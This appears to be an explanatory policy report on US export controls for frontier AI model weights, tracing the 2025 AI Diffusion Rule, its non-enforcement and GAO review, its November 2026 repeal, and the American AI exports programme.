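# Proposals for Controlling Frontier AI Model Weights After the 2025 Diffusion Rule

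## What the 2025 rule controlled and how export controls work

An export control requires a company to get the government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In January 2025 the United States issued its first export control on AI model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. The control was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian goods and technology with military uses.

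Most of the rule dealt with advanced AI chips, and BIS never enforced it. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not do so, according to an update in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Commerce formally repealed the rule in November 2026, as Gayed reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). The rule was still the first attempt to define in regulation which weights matter, who may hold them and where.

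### Why a copy of the weights matters

To build an AI model, engineers first choose a sequence of mathematical operations, called the architecture, and write it in code. At this stage, the program produces nonsense from any input. Developers then train it by running large quantities of data through it while an optimisation algorithm repeatedly adjusts its numerical parameters until the outputs are good. The finished parameters are called the model's weights.

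The weights are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Architectures and supporting code are often public, or a competent rival can work them out. BIS noted that producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights avoids the expense of training them.

A copy of the weights also works without the developer. When people use a chatbot over the internet, the company behind it can watch for abuse, close accounts and make the model refuse dangerous requests. Somebody who holds the weights can run the model on private machines and more easily remove those refusals. Because weights are a computer file, a smuggler who diverts one set can also pass on any number of copies, which is not possible with chips. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtains the weights once and so has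 the model's full capabilities permanently.

The 2025 control on model weights covered only closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model. It did not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### How an American export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives BIS its authority, which BIS exercises through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). ECRA exempts BIS from the usual requirement to propose a rule and take comments before it takes effect. BIS could therefore issue the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards.

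An exporter first checks the item against BIS's list of controlled items, where each entry has an export control classification number, or ECCN. BIS gave model weights the number 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, as opposed to equipment (A) or software (D). Entries usually depend on a technical measurement. One entry, for instance, covers chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more.

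Classification alone does not oblige anyone to ask permission. That depends on where the item is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it:

- **Destination.** BIS sorts countries into groups. The one that matters most here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, China and Russia among them.
- **User.** BIS also keeps an Entity List of named organisations to which exporters may not ship controlled items without a licence.
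- **Use.** A recent case appears in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026): since November 2026 exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips that will sit in a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau.

The EAR cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and some transfers within a single foreign country. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats that as a "deemed export" to the person's country. The foreign direct product rules extend American jurisdiction to certain items made abroad with American technology or equipment.

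When an export requires a licence, the exporter first checks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions. If none applies, the exporter applies for a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application under a policy announced in advance. That policy may be to presume approval, decide case by case, presume denial, or refuse outright. The review policy can matter more than the licence requirement itself. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, so exporters still had to apply but had a much better chance of approval.

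### The weight control

ECCN 4E091 covered the parameters of any closed-weight model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The law firm Steptoe (2025) estimated that this much computing cost about $70 million. Exporters needed a licence to send such weights to any country, including Canada. BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial because it judged that even one diversion could cause extreme harm.

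A new licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, covered companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allied countries and territories. They could receive controlled weights without a licence application and store them anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, provided that the site met BIS's security standards.

If a developer in another country trained a model past the threshold on chips subject to the EAR, the weights also fell under American jurisdiction. BIS had found that many foreign developers used such chips.

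The entry excluded models whose weights the developer had published, models built from published ones with modest extra training, and closed models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best published model. BIS also placed no new restriction on using models through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

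### What depended on the country tiers

The rule divided countries into three groups, which commentators soon called tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5. All other countries were in the middle tier.

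| Tier | Advanced chips | Closed weights above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Top | No licence for companies headquartered there, on certain conditions | No licence for companies headquartered there, if storage was secure |
| Middle | Presumption of approval up to a national cap | Presumption of denial for companies headquartered there |
| Bottom | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial for companies headquartered there |

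The middle tier was the most contentious. Each country in it had a cap on chips for 2025 to 2027, which Steptoe estimated at about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, although data centre operators who passed a security review could obtain more. Critics argued that the caps would push undecided countries towards Chinese suppliers, and Poland and Israel resented being placed in this tier. These complaints were mainly about chips, but the restrictions on model weights were even tighter. A company headquartered in Warsaw faced the same presumption of denial for weights as one headquartered in Beijing.

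The allied exception and the review policy both depended entirely on the top-tier list. The operative text, reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws and policies as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), applies a presumption of denial only to users headquartered outside the top tier, although one passage of BIS's explanation describes that presumption as covering every application involving controlled weights. Two smaller provisions used the same list. Permanent employees of top-tier companies could work with controlled weights without a deemed-export licence, whatever their nationality. BIS also warned cloud companies that training a model above the threshold for a customer headquartered outside the top tier was a red flag, since the customer might well transfer the weights to its home country.

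The definition of ECCN 4E091 did not depend on the tiers, so deleting the list of allies from the rule would not have changed which models the definition covered.

BIS used computing power as what it called a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, and it specified how to count the operations used in training. In a very simple model with N parameters, passing one item of training data forward takes 2N operations and working backwards to correct the parameters takes another 4N, so training on D items takes 6ND operations. By that formula, a model with one trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations at about 17 trillion items of data. The total included later fine-tuning but not the collection and curation of data.

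The threshold could also rise. An exporter had to work out how many operations it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model that matched the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. Closed models trained with fewer operations were exempt. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model when a better one was available for download. So the control would cover fewer closed models as open-weight developers came closer to the frontier, without any decision by BIS to relax it.

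Training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. BIS said that more computing goes with better performance for a fixed architecture, but architectures and training methods change. BIS also observed that closed developers had private algorithmic advances that gave them more capability from the same amount of computing. A developer with good enough methods could therefore build a dangerous model below the threshold. BIS acknowledged that better measures might emerge.

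### Five ways to obtain a model's capabilities

A foreign actor could obtain an American model's capabilities by receiving the weights in an authorised transfer, stealing them, downloading them after publication, using the model remotely, or training another model on its outputs (distillation). Export licensing clearly covers only authorised transfers. It could cover publication if BIS changed its regulations, and remote access if using a model over a network counts as an export, which is disputed. It does not directly cover theft or distillation.

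Licensing is meant for **authorised transfers**. For example, a developer might want to place its weights in a data centre in India to give customers there faster service. Both parties are known and have reason to obey the law, and BIS can refuse the transfer or set terms. BIS wrote the allied exception partly because it accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad.

**Theft** is harder to control through export licensing, because a thief does not apply for a licence. BIS addressed it indirectly, by restricting exports and attaching security conditions to those it allowed. Each copy abroad is another target, even in an allied country, so fewer exports should mean fewer thefts. The 2025 rule required the operator to keep the weights on dedicated devices, vet staff and limit how fast data could leave through any interface with access to the weights. If an interface was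 fast enough for somebody to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-secured API. But licence conditions bind only those who export. A developer that keeps its weights on servers in the United States needs no export licence, so BIS cannot use one to set security requirements for those weights.

The obstacle to controlling the publication of weights is partly legal and partly a policy choice. The EAR do not control technology that its owner has published, and ECCN 4E091 likewise excluded published weights. BIS also argued that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks "for now". It knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, thought the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and valued what small companies and safety researchers did with them. A government could in principle require a licence before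 a developer posts its weights, but the requirement would have no effect once they are online.

With **remote access**, the weights stay where they are and only questions and answers cross the border. BIS deliberately left this route open because it wanted to control where weights were stored while letting foreign customers keep using the models, and a developer that runs the model itself can still cut a customer off. Chips raise a similar problem, since a Chinese company can rent them in a third country. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) presents the agency's November 2026 chip rule as a way to stop companies from evading shipment controls through such rentals. That rule works by licensing the chips shipped to foreign data centres, but no comparable object leaves the country when a developer serves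 a model from the United States.

**Distillation** is even harder to control through licensing. The distiller puts many questions to a model and trains a new model on the answers, which passes on some of the original's ability. The answers are ordinary text or code, which ECCN 4E091 did not cover. BIS's rules for counting training operations addressed part of the problem. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the new model's total. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations spent training it. A small model distilled in this way from a closed model above 10^26 operations would therefore have counted as above 10^26 itself. But the distiller would already have had the capability, and would have needed a licence only to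 export or transfer the new weights, if they fell under American jurisdiction. The requirement did not apply if the distiller published the weights.

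## How the rule was suspended, then formally removed

The weight control took effect on January 13, 2025. That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but the control, ECCN 4E091, stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months. Throughout that time, the law still required a licence to send controlled weights abroad.

### The announcement of May 2025

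In a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, imposed burdensome requirements on companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS planned to publish a regulation formalising the rescission and to issue a replacement "in the future", but gave no date for either.

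These were objections to the rule as a whole. The complaint about second-tier status was relevant to weights, since companies headquartered in that tier faced a presumption of denial. But the press release does not mention model weights, and BIS did not dispute its own argument from four months earlier that a single diverted copy of a model could do extreme harm.

BIS also issued three guidance documents that day, all about chips. It alerted companies to the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend chips, warned of the possible consequences of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models, and advised American companies on protecting their supply chains against diversion. The warning about training came closest to addressing model weights, but it concerned Chinese companies building their own models on American hardware and would not have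 stopped anyone from sending a finished American model abroad.

Nvidia, which had opposed the rule from the start, welcomed its end as an opportunity for American jobs and infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). But the rule had not legally ended. BIS had published two versions of the press release. In the web version, Commerce "announced" a rescission, while in the PDF, dated a day earlier, it "initiated" one. Commerce later explained that it had only begun the process of rescinding the rule.

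It was also unclear how much of the rule BIS meant to rescind. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, which included a plan to rescind "portions" of the rule and issue a more streamlined framework for deploying American AI technology abroad. Under that wording, BIS could have kept the control on model weights.

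### The draft that Commerce withdrew

A possible replacement reached the last stage of review in early 2026. On February 26, a notice appeared on the website of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations before agencies publish them. The draft was titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", after the administration's July 2025 AI strategy.

Alper and Nellis, reporting for Reuters on March 5, described a document setting out the proposals. The conditions would have grown stricter with the number of chips:

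- Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the recipient would have to use software that stopped anyone from linking them to other chips in a cluster.
- Foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would need their government to give assurances to the United States.
- Installations of up to 200,000 chips could also require visits from American export control officials.
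- For 200,000 chips or more, officials were considering requiring the foreign country to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

The draft would have addressed the complaint about second-tier status by extending licensing to close allies as well. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) describes it as requiring American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the rule could help curb the diversion of chips to China, but he thought the licence requirements were too broad and was concerned that the administration would use them as leverage in negotiations with allies. Commerce replied that it would not return to the Biden framework. It wanted to formalise the approach it took in its deals with Saudi Arabia and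 the United Arab Emirates, which had agreed to invest in the United States in return for chips.

Alper and Nellis also reported that the draft did not cover exports of model weights. So by March 2026 at the latest, officials were working on a replacement rule for hardware only.

Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13. Freifeld, also of Reuters, quoted an American official as saying that it had always been a draft and that all discussions had been preliminary. A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to combine global AI supremacy with national security. The old rule remained in the regulations, and Commerce no longer had a replacement under review.

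### Why non-enforcement was itself a rule

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, challenged the way Commerce suspended the rule. On November 19, 2025, she asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the rescission announced in May counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

That act, passed in 1996, requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to disapprove it using special procedures. If the president signs the resolution of disapproval, or Congress overrides a veto, the rule loses its force and the agency may not issue another in substantially the same form. Commerce had submitted nothing, because it did not consider its press release a rule.

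GAO ruled on May 12, 2026, almost exactly a year after the announcement. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, treated the press release as two separate actions.

Commerce's plan to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule would require a rulemaking, and GAO knew of no step Commerce had taken toward one. The plan was therefore not a final action, so Congress could not yet review it. Commerce told GAO that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the rulemaking was complete. GAO found the relevant provisions still there in April 2026, including the licence requirement for model weights and the warning to cloud companies about training models for certain foreign customers.

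The other action, the instruction not to enforce the rule, was already complete. The Congressional Review Act uses the definition of a rule in the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make regulations. Under that definition, a rule is roughly an agency statement that applies to the future and either carries out law or policy or describes the agency's procedures. Commerce had told every company subject to the AI Diffusion Rule how it would treat them from then on, and had called this a change of policy. GAO concluded that the instruction met the definition.

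The first of Commerce's two objections was that the press release was only an early step and so failed a federal appeals court's test for final agency action. GAO answered that courts use the test to decide when someone may sue an agency, not when Congress may review the agency's actions. In any case, Commerce had not invited comments on the instruction to enforcement staff or presented it as provisional.

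Commerce's second objection was that agencies are free to decide how they enforce the law. The Congressional Review Act exempts rules of agency procedure that do not substantially affect outsiders, and Commerce cited two earlier decisions in which GAO had applied that exemption. One concerned a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally, and the other the end of a programme that returned some migrants to Mexico to await their hearings. GAO replied that in both cases immigration statutes fixed the migrants' rights, and the agencies had only changed how they used their discretion. It thought the AI case was closer to one from January 2026, in which a regulator had changed certain credit unions' obligations by announcing in a press statement that they no longer had to report their income from overdraft fees.

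An earlier GAO decision about student loans was harder to distinguish. The Education Department had announced that for twelve months it would not report borrowers who missed payments to credit bureaus or send them to debt collectors. GAO had found this exempt because the borrowers still legally owed the money. Commerce could have made a similar argument, since exporters of model weights still legally needed a licence. GAO reasoned that the Education Department had only postponed enforcement while payments fell due and interest built up, whereas Commerce was acting as though the AI Diffusion Rule no longer existed. GAO could also point to Commerce's own statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is difficult to reconcile with the claim that the policy was an internal matter.

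The decision did not oblige BIS to start enforcing the weight control. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18. Senators have used that step to open the disapproval procedure for rules that agencies never submitted. A resolution against the non-enforcement policy would still have needed President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Exporters still faced a legal risk that was hard to measure. The law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule and specifically mentioned exporters of model weights. The government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, so a later administration could in principle pursue a transfer made while BIS was not enforcing the rule. Pillsbury thought companies could argue that they had relied on the press release. It also pointed to General Prohibition 10, the part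 of the EAR that forbids dealing in an item that one knows was exported unlawfully.

### A gap in the chip controls

BIS soon had to clarify its policy on a different point, because exporters could reasonably wonder whether an older licence requirement still applied. Since November 2023, BIS had required a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company's data centre was. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into its new worldwide licence requirement, which BIS had now stopped enforcing.

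BIS answered on May 31, 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the licence requirement still applied to those companies and that the non-enforcement policy covered only chips going to others. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reported that, until then, the best American chips may have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia, in unknown numbers. BIS did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

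The guidance does not cover model weights. BIS could fall back on a 2023 requirement for chips, but ECCN 4E091 was its first requirement for weights. The decision not to enforce the rule therefore suspended the weight control even for transfers to China.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS formally removed the rule on November 19, 2026, exactly a year after Warren's request, through an interim final rule mainly about chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to the BIS press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the interim rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations remarked, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (quoted in Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

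The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, wherever earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence". A footnote attributes the change to an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. In the rule, "advanced SI model" means an advanced AI model, not necessarily one that is more intelligent than people.

BIS removed every part of the weight control. Gayed, who read the 30-page rule, lists the deletions: ECCN 4E091, the licence requirement for weights, the provision that extended American jurisdiction to certain weights produced abroad, the red flag for cloud companies, and the definition of "model weights". BIS also deleted the exception for allied companies and the list of countries it depended on. Morrison Foerster also reports that BIS removed ECCN 4E091.

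However, BIS kept parts of the 2025 rule. Morrison Foerster notes that it retained a licence exception for manufacturing advanced computing equipment and worldwide US jurisdiction over certain foreign-made chips. BIS could have kept the weight control in the same way.

BIS does not explain why it left weights uncontrolled, either in its summary of the rule or in its list of the rule's aims. In the summary, BIS says only that the changes formalise the rescission announced in May 2025 and that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. The objections of May 2025 are therefore the closest thing to an official explanation, but they were not specifically about weights.

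The new restrictions concern computing power. Exporters need a licence to send chips to a data centre that serves companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau if they know of that use and the computing power supplied exceeds a total processing performance of 12,000,000. That threshold equals 2,500 chips rated at 4,800 each, or fewer chips if they are more powerful. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several sites.

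A data centre also needs a licence if it starts supplying such customers after receiving the chips, and those already supplying them had 90 days to get one. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts, because it did not think they posed the same threat.

The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. The November rule narrows that position, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to train a powerful model on rented American chips. It does not address the danger that the 2025 weight control covered, which was that the company would obtain a model an American developer had already trained.

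BIS also restored the chip licence requirements that had applied to three of its country groups before 2025 and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter files reports. The Secretary of Commerce may add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

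### One transfer on three dates

Suppose an American developer wants to send the weights of a closed model to a cloud company headquartered in Brazil. Training the model took 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold in ECCN 4E091. The model is also better than any open-weight model, so the exemption for weaker closed models does not apply.

In June 2025 the developer needs a licence under the regulations as written. Brazil is in the middle tier, so BIS's published policy is a presumption of denial. The allied exception does not apply because it depends on where the recipient has its headquarters, not the developer. The developer could send the same weights to an American cloud company's data centre in São Paulo without applying for a licence if the site met the security conditions. But BIS has announced that it will not enforce these requirements. If the developer sends the weights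 to the Brazilian company without a licence, it breaks the written rule but has little prospect of a penalty under the current policy, although the government has until June 2030 to bring a case.

In late May 2026 the written requirement is the same and BIS is still not enforcing it. But the developer's legal position is somewhat weaker, because GAO has found that Commerce should have submitted the non-enforcement policy to Congress before it took effect. A lawyer could still cite the press release to defend the transfer, but would have to explain why the company relied on a policy that GAO considered procedurally defective. The developer should also repeat its comparison with the best open-weight model, because the weights may have become exempt if a better one has appeared since June 2025. The May 31 guidance covers only chips, so it does not affect the transfer.

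By late November 2026 ECCN 4E091 no longer exists, and neither the model's size nor its destination requires the developer to get a licence before sending the weights to Brazil. The developer must still check BIS's rules on prohibited users and uses. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single developer by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. The security conditions are also gone, so the developer and the cloud company decide between themselves how to protect the file.

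The Brazilian company now has more difficulty obtaining the chips to run the model. Because it is not American-owned, anyone exporting advanced chips to it needs a licence. BIS has therefore singled out Brazil as a diversion risk for hardware while allowing the weights, which are much easier to copy, to go there without a licence.

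## The July 2025 AI Action Plan and the programme to export American AI

On July 23, 2025, ten weeks after BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration published a national AI strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The same day, President Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of American AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that the Biden administration had relied mainly on restricting chips, while Trump's plan made the spread of American technology a "cornerstone" of American leadership.

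### What the Action Plan recommends

The Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is a list of recommendations to federal agencies and does not propose a licence for model weights. Its only specific new export control would cover the sub-systems inside chip-making machines. The United States and its allies already restricted the main machines but not many of their components.

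The Plan discusses models mostly as products to export. The administration wanted to export the full "stack" of American AI, meaning hardware, models, software, applications and standards, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". It argued that these countries would turn to America's rivals if the United States failed to meet their demand. The Commerce Department was to gather proposals from groups of companies, and other agencies were to help close deals that met "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", which the Plan does not specify.

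The administration wanted stricter enforcement of chip export controls. It asked agencies to explore location verification, which would use features of the chips to check that they were not in countries of concern. Commerce was to work with intelligence officials to spot new diversion routes, and to monitor more end users in high-risk countries, especially where BIS had no export control officer.

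The administration also wanted allies to adopt American controls and not "backfill", meaning supply what American companies are barred from supplying. It proposed using the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs against allies that backfilled. BIS made a similar threat in its November 2026 chip rule, under which countries that tolerate evasion could face consequences including import restrictions and a lower status in the American export control system.

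One of the Plan's recommendations on allies is to agree controls on the "AI tech stack" among groups of willing countries, rather than rely on treaty bodies alone. The administration counted models as part of the stack, so such an agreement could in principle cover their weights, but the Plan does not describe what a control on models would look like.

The administration used the Plan to encourage open-weight models. It argued that start-ups could adapt them without depending on one supplier, that businesses and governments could use them on data too sensitive to send to a closed-model company, and that academics needed weights for rigorous experiments. It also saw "geostrategic value" in American open models because they might become global standards. The administration said the decision to release a model was "fundamentally up to the developer", but recommended easier access to large-scale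 computing for start-ups and academics, and help for small businesses that wanted to adopt open models. BIS had also declined to control published weights in January 2025, but only "for now", a qualification that the Plan does not include.

The plan briefly recommends that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the intelligence agencies help leading developers protect against theft by hackers and disloyal insiders. It sets no minimum security standard for the companies. It also calls for technical standards for data centres that could withstand the most capable state attackers, but only for military and intelligence use. None of the recommended actions addresses distillation.

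### The executive order

The export programme rests on Executive Order 14320, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to establish an American AI Exports Program and to invite proposals from consortia, which are groups of companies bidding together. Each consortium had to offer a "full-stack" package with five layers:

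1. computer hardware, data centre storage, cloud services and networking
2. systems for preparing and labelling data
3. AI models and systems
4. measures to secure those models and systems
5. applications for particular uses, such as education, healthcare or farming

For example, a foreign health ministry could buy servers, tools for organising patient records, a language model, protection against hackers and a finished application for its clinics from one group of suppliers.

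Proposals also had to name target countries or regions, list the federal support the companies wanted, and explain in general terms who would build, own and operate the data centres. The last item matters for controlling weights because whoever operates the data centre may also hold the model.

The order makes security measures one of the five layers but sets no standard for them. Every proposal must comply with American export controls, rules on outbound investment and policies on end users, and the order cites the chapter of the US Code that contains ECRA. It therefore creates no exemption from licensing, and it adds no licence requirement.

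The order sets aside no funds and draws on existing federal programmes, so its support depends on what Congress appropriates. A group of agencies chaired by the Secretary of State coordinates loans and loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance, and technical assistance such as feasibility studies.

### From the order to 33 packages

Commerce took more than eight months to open applications. In October 2025 the International Trade Administration (2025), the part of Commerce that helps American companies sell abroad, asked for public comments on the programme. Soon afterwards the Hyperdimensional newsletter article *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"* described "a great deal of confusion" inside and outside government about what the stack meant and how to carry out the order.

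Commerce set the terms in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), and accepted applications from April 1 to June 30. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that offers all five layers to foreign markets in general, so it did not have to name a buyer. An American company had to lead it as the "anchor member". The company supplying the largest share of each layer by value also had to be a member.

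Many of the detailed conditions concern nationality:

- **Hardware.** Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value comes from the United States.
- **Models.** Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of any company that owns a model in the package. No "country of concern", a category in the 2026 defence authorisation act that includes China, may own or control a stake in it.
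- **Open-weight models.** A foreign open-weight model can qualify if a company that meets those ownership tests deploys, adapts, secures and supports it. Models from developers in countries of concern remain excluded.
- **Foreign champions.** In exceptional cases Commerce may let a foreign company supply the models or the largest share of the hardware, but only in a package for that company's home country.

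An American company could therefore build a package around a French open-weight model but not a Chinese one, even though anyone can download both. These conditions determine whose technology the United States promotes, but have little effect on who obtains a copy of an American model.

In return, American officials include a designated consortium in the list they present to foreign buyers. The consortium may also get introductions to foreign governments, priority review of related export licence applications, and priority when officials refer projects to federal lenders. The Commerce Department warned that designation did not guarantee a licence, financing or a sale.

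Companies submitted 78 applications to the export programme, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times what the department had expected, the news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also worried that Commerce and the State Department had too few staff for their growing commercial diplomacy work.

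The department had intended to check each application within 14 business days and decide on it within another 60 days. On that timetable, even a complete application filed on the last day would have had an answer by late September. Commerce named the first 33 consortia on November 16. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, in line with the administration's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence".

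Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, and some lead more than one, according to INDIA New England News' *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected for U.S. AI Export Initiative* (2026). The leaders include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks, Snowflake and Salesforce. Salesforce's package would give customers AI agents through its cloud platform, running on its own models and other companies' models (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

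A second, "on-demand" phase opened for applications on November 30. Stan reports that it lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering the full stack. Protective measures were one of the stack's five compulsory layers, so Commerce would have to require them separately for single deals. The change could therefore weaken the programme's already loose security requirement.

The largest recent agreement came from direct talks between governments. On November 23, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, worth tens of billions of dollars (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. Like earlier Gulf deals, the agreement sets security requirements for physical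 and remote access and requires operators to check who their customers are. BIS will monitor compliance.

A House bill, the Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act (H.R. 6996), also addresses export promotion. A statute could make the policy more secure than the executive order does, because a later president can revoke the order and it gives companies no enforceable right to support. The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

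### What the packages mean for weights

Some foreign customers will not be satisfied with remote access to servers in the United States. If a government wants its data to stay in its own country, the developer has to place the weights there, in a data centre run by either an American company or a foreign operator.

The Qatar deal provides computing power for both QAI and American operators. The AI Diffusion Rule would have applied a presumption of denial to QAI, but not to a secure site run by an American company. The new deal distinguishes between the two only to divide up the chips, and the announcement does not mention weights.

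The conditions on a package could do some of the work of a licence. Commerce already asks who will operate the data centres and how the consortium will secure the models. It could refuse to designate a package unless the developer kept control of its weights. BIS could also attach terms to the chip licences that many foreign data centres need, for example by requiring an operator to get approval before it installed a powerful closed model. The existing programme is much looser than the weight control was:

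| | Weight control of 2025 | Export programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone exporting closed weights above the threshold | Companies that choose to apply |
| What officials know about the recipient | A named recipient in each licence application | Target markets, but not necessarily a buyer |
| Where closed weights may go | Approved by licence, or under the allied exception | No condition in the call for proposals |
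| Security | Specific rules, such as dedicated devices and limits on how fast data could leave | Measures that the consortium itself proposes |
| Main leverage | Penalties for exporting without permission | Government support, which officials can withhold |

There is little evidence that package conditions restrict weights in practice. The call for proposals contains nothing on where a consortium may keep closed weights or who may hold them. Commerce does consider whether a package's security is consistent with American standards, and it names the Cybersecurity Framework and a catalogue of baseline security controls, both from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These are general standards for computer systems, and a consortium may use "comparable frameworks" suited to the foreign market instead.

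The Gulf deals offer somewhat better evidence. Guards, restrictions on remote access and customer checks make it harder to steal anything in a data centre, including weights, but they would not stop a developer from voluntarily giving its weights to the operator. Individual licences and contracts may contain stricter terms that neither side has published.

The programme's requirement to obey export law has also lost most of its effect on model weights. Applicants had to identify any items that might fall under the EAR. When applications closed in June 2026, ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations, so a consortium planning to export a powerful closed model had a reason to list the model. BIS deleted the entry on November 19, three days after Commerce named the 33 consortia. Weights now generally need no licence, so the programme's promise of priority licence review has little value for them.

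### The argument over promotion

The administration wants to promote AI exports because it expects foreign buyers to get AI elsewhere if the United States doesn't supply it, and fears that countries which build on Chinese chips and models will depend on China for years. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, argued in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that continued American leadership depends on exporting AI to allies. The backlash from allies and partners against the country tiers, which CNAS noted, lends this argument some support.

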